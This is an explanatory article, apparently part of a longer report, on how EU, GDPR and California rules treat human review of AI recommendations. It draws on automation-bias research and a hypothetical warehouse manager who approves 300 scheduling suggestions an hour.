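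Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight has to suit the risks, the context and how independently the system acts, so for some systems a supervisor who watches and can intervene may be enough. But if software identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses can be exempt.

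The company using the system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, as worded before the Act was amended in 2026. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell employees and their representatives before using it at work. If the company controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative.

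Neither article specifies how much time an overseer should have. "Support" could include time, but an employer could dispute that. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act concentrates on the makers of AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In the example, the maker could put a warning about automation bias on every screen, but the employer decided on 300 approvals an hour.

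### Which tools count as high-risk

Most of the tools in the earlier sections aren't high-risk under the Act. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses including credit scoring, school admissions, policing and employment, but not ordering stock. Its only entry on pricing concerns life and health insurance, so it doesn't cover a system like Zara's. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, but software that plans orders or prices normally isn't.

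Annex III does, however, cover employment tools intended to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits", or to monitor and evaluate workers. The European Commission gives the example of a scheduling system at a retail or logistics company that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts and ratings, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. This is high-risk because it judges individuals and affects their pay. Software that tracks parcels and alerts an employee when one goes astray is not high-risk, and neither is an app that suggests busy areas to couriers, provided that ignoring its suggestions is neither penalised nor recorded.

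The invented manager's software is therefore probably high-risk if it chooses employees by their past speed or attendance. It probably isn't if it uses only package volumes and reports how many people each area needs, much like Amazon's load-balancing tool.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a manager's approval or other human intervention doesn't by itself take a system off the high-risk list, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Some systems on the list can be exempt from the requirements because they do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as compiling attendance records. But a system that profiles people, for example by predicting how reliable they are, can't use this exemption, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker. The guidelines were still a draft in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

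None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council approved on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

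Some systems may never have to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Before the amendment passed, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that hiring systems could stay outside it indefinitely (Soares, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, 2026). The same could be true of a shift scheduler that goes on sale in 2026.

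### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), three conditions must be met: the decision is about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. An order for 113 units of stock fails the first condition. Moving an employee to another task for an hour may fail the third, but choosing who gets enough shifts to earn a living probably meets it.

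The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having a person click "approve", but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made a similar escape harder in December 2023. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA supplied the score, and a bank decided whether to grant the loan. The judges ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, they reasoned that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and that counting only the bank's step as a decision would leave a gap in people's legal protection.

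If the warehouse manager approves 297 of every 300 recommendations, the arrangement looks similar to the one in the ruling. But the ruling concerned an agency that sent its scores to another company, so it fits best if an outside vendor ranks the employees and the warehouse follows the ranking. A court would have to extend the reasoning to cover a warehouse that runs its own software.

A manager who approves nearly every recommendation may still be checking them. If 99% of 300 recommendations are right, a perfect checker would approve 297. To find out whether the manager is checking, the company could plant 20 recommendations it knows are wrong, block them from taking effect, and count how many the manager rejects. Rejecting only 2, rather than 18, would show that the manager is mostly approving without checking.

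### California's definition of human involvement

California has the most explicit test of the three. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 but give businesses until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for automated decisions. These requirements apply when a company uses technology to make a significant decision about a California resident without human involvement. According to the employment law firm Littler, significant decisions include hiring, pay, dismissal and the assignment of work.

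Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three-part definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer does not meet all three requirements, the company has to assess the risks, notify people before using the software, explain its use on request and generally let people opt out.

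*FSOR Appendix B* records the California Privacy Protection Agency's replies to public comments on its draft regulations. Critics asked the agency to require explicitly that reviewers have enough time. It declined, replying that reviewers must analyse the output, which already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". It added that they don't have to examine all the available information. Some businesses worried that the rules would cover ordinary inventory systems, but the agency replied that they cover only significant decisions about people.

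The hypothetical manager has the authority to reject a recommendation and may well understand the software. But three seconds is hardly enough time to analyse a recommendation, so roughly 270 of the 300 approvals would probably fail the test. The 31 proper checks would probably pass. It is less clear whether every short move between tasks is significant enough to count as an assignment of work under the regulations.

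The same approval can therefore have different legal effects. In California, a genuine review takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, so a company has a reason to describe its reviews as genuine. Under the AI Act, a high-risk scheduler stays high-risk no matter how carefully a manager checks it.

### Do people catch the errors?

These laws all give weight to a person's ability to notice that the software is wrong. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) examines an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that raises doubts about that ability. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, which wasn't obvious from their CVs. Some recruiters had no help, some had an AI that was right 75% of the time, and some had one that was right 85% of the time. He told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was.

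| Recruiter's help | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy of recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, and their judgement didn't improve with practice. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". He explained it with a mathematical model in which people have less reason to work hard when the AI is good.

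If 15% of the 300 recommendations were wrong, the warehouse manager would come across a mistake every 80 seconds on average, compared with every 20 minutes if only 1% were wrong. At the lower rate, looking for mistakes would seem like a waste of time.

But automation bias can't fully explain the recruiters' results. If they had always accepted the better AI's advice, they would have been right 85% of the time. They scored 10.6 points lower, so they must have rejected correct advice for at least about five of the 44 applicants. Collins concludes that companies should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The recruiters' lower effort and their bad overrides are separate problems, and making recruiters more alert might fix only the first.

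The experiment is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Collins worked out the recruiters' accuracy from the statistical results in an unpublished working paper, and the gap between the two AI groups is only one point. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a measure that took their confidence into account, but the difference was barely statistically significant. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the AI's accuracy did. Collins expects the findings on time and effort to hold up better than those on accuracy.

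Work from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with both problems. Silverline's operators looked at parts far less often once a robot inspected them, though the robot was partly meant to save them that effort. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, people gave an algorithm much the same weight whatever they knew themselves, so they relied on it too much in some cases and too little in others. In the 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI, people and AI together still did worse on average than the better of the two alone. None of these studies directly measured how many bad recommendations a busy warehouse or shop manager would catch.

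### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and he argues that the requirement then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Officials and vendors can point to the person in charge of checking it, and they feel less pressure to ask whether they should use it at all. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, has a similar worry: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

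In the warehouse, the company could truthfully say that a manager had approved every move. If the software sent someone with a bad back to load containers, the record would show the manager's approval, even though the decision took three seconds. Holding the manager mainly responsible would be unfair, because the company chose the software and the pace. The AI Act sensibly places the duties in Articles 14 and 26 on the maker and the employer rather than the individual overseer, though an employer can still blame a manager internally.

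Some critics in California feared that companies would use token reviewers to avoid the rules, as they said businesses had done under a New York City law on hiring software. The agency replied that its test depends on what the reviewer does, so a company can't exempt itself by merely claiming to have one. That will protect people only if somebody checks what reviewers do, and an outsider can't tell a three-second approval from a careful one.

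Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the decision to democratic review. His argument concerns governments, and democratic review of every warehouse's scheduling software would be excessive. But a company could easily test its own oversight by planting errors during a trial and counting how many its managers catch. If they catch hardly any, their approval is no reason to trust the software.

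### Time, information, authority and feedback

A reasonable reply to Green is that oversight often fails because companies set it up badly. An approver needs enough time, the right information, the authority to say no, and a way to learn from the results. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Time matters less when everything relevant is on the screen. The Siemens inspectors needed only about five seconds per circuit board. The warehouse manager has more than twice as long but needs to know things that may not be on the screen, such as whether a truck is at the gate. Giving the manager fewer cases would help, and so would choosing them better. Suppose the software flagged 60 doubtful recommendations that included 12 of the 15 errors. If the manager spent the 31 proper checks on those, the manager would be expected to catch 6.2 errors (12 × 31 / 60) instead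 of 1.55. The three unflagged errors would probably be missed, so the manager should also check a few unflagged cases.

The evidence is strongest for giving people more information. The heat map helped the Siemens inspectors without extra time, and people in one of Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments predicted better once they knew which inputs the algorithm used. For the manager, a note such as "based on package volume only, does not include late trucks" might be more useful than a general warning about automation bias. But information doesn't always help people resist bad advice, and the heat maps shown to the radiologists apparently didn't.

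Giving people the authority to overrule the AI has mixed effects. It helped with the more promising half of the price changes at Zalando and with new products at the car-parts chain, but it did harm with older car parts and with most of the judges in the bail study. People also need to know what authority they have. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI. A manager shouldn't have to ask that when an employee's safety is at stake.

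The best evidence for giving people feedback along with explanations is Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, though it is not conclusive. The warehouse could compare each approved move with what happened in both areas over the next hour. The logs that the AI Act will require could help if they also record what the manager did and why.

### How companies divide the work

Companies don't have to rely on approval alone. For *Beyond human-in-the-loop* (2025), Hao, Demir and Eyers interviewed 28 people at nine firms known for using AI in operations. They included operations managers, data scientists and algorithm engineers. The firms' work included scheduling, automated warehousing, demand forecasting and factory robotics.

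The interviews suggest that AI handles routine, well-structured work, where its speed and ability to find patterns are most useful, while people interpret the results, apply their knowledge of the situation and deal with ethical questions, especially when conditions are uncertain. People contribute before, during and after the software's use, so Hao and colleagues find the phrase "human-in-the-loop" too static. For example, the engineer who decides what data the scheduling software may use affects every recommendation the manager later sees.

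The nine firms are leaders in AI, so an ordinary warehouse may work differently. Interviews also can't measure how many mistakes people catch. But this division of work is a better use of the invented manager's hour than 300 approvals. The manager could help set the rules for moving people, let the software make routine moves that employees can refuse, and spend 90 seconds on each of the 40 cases that most need a person. The routine moves would then be fully automated, so in California any significant decisions among them would clearly fall under the rules on automated decisions. The 300 quick approvals probably wouldn't have avoided those rules either.
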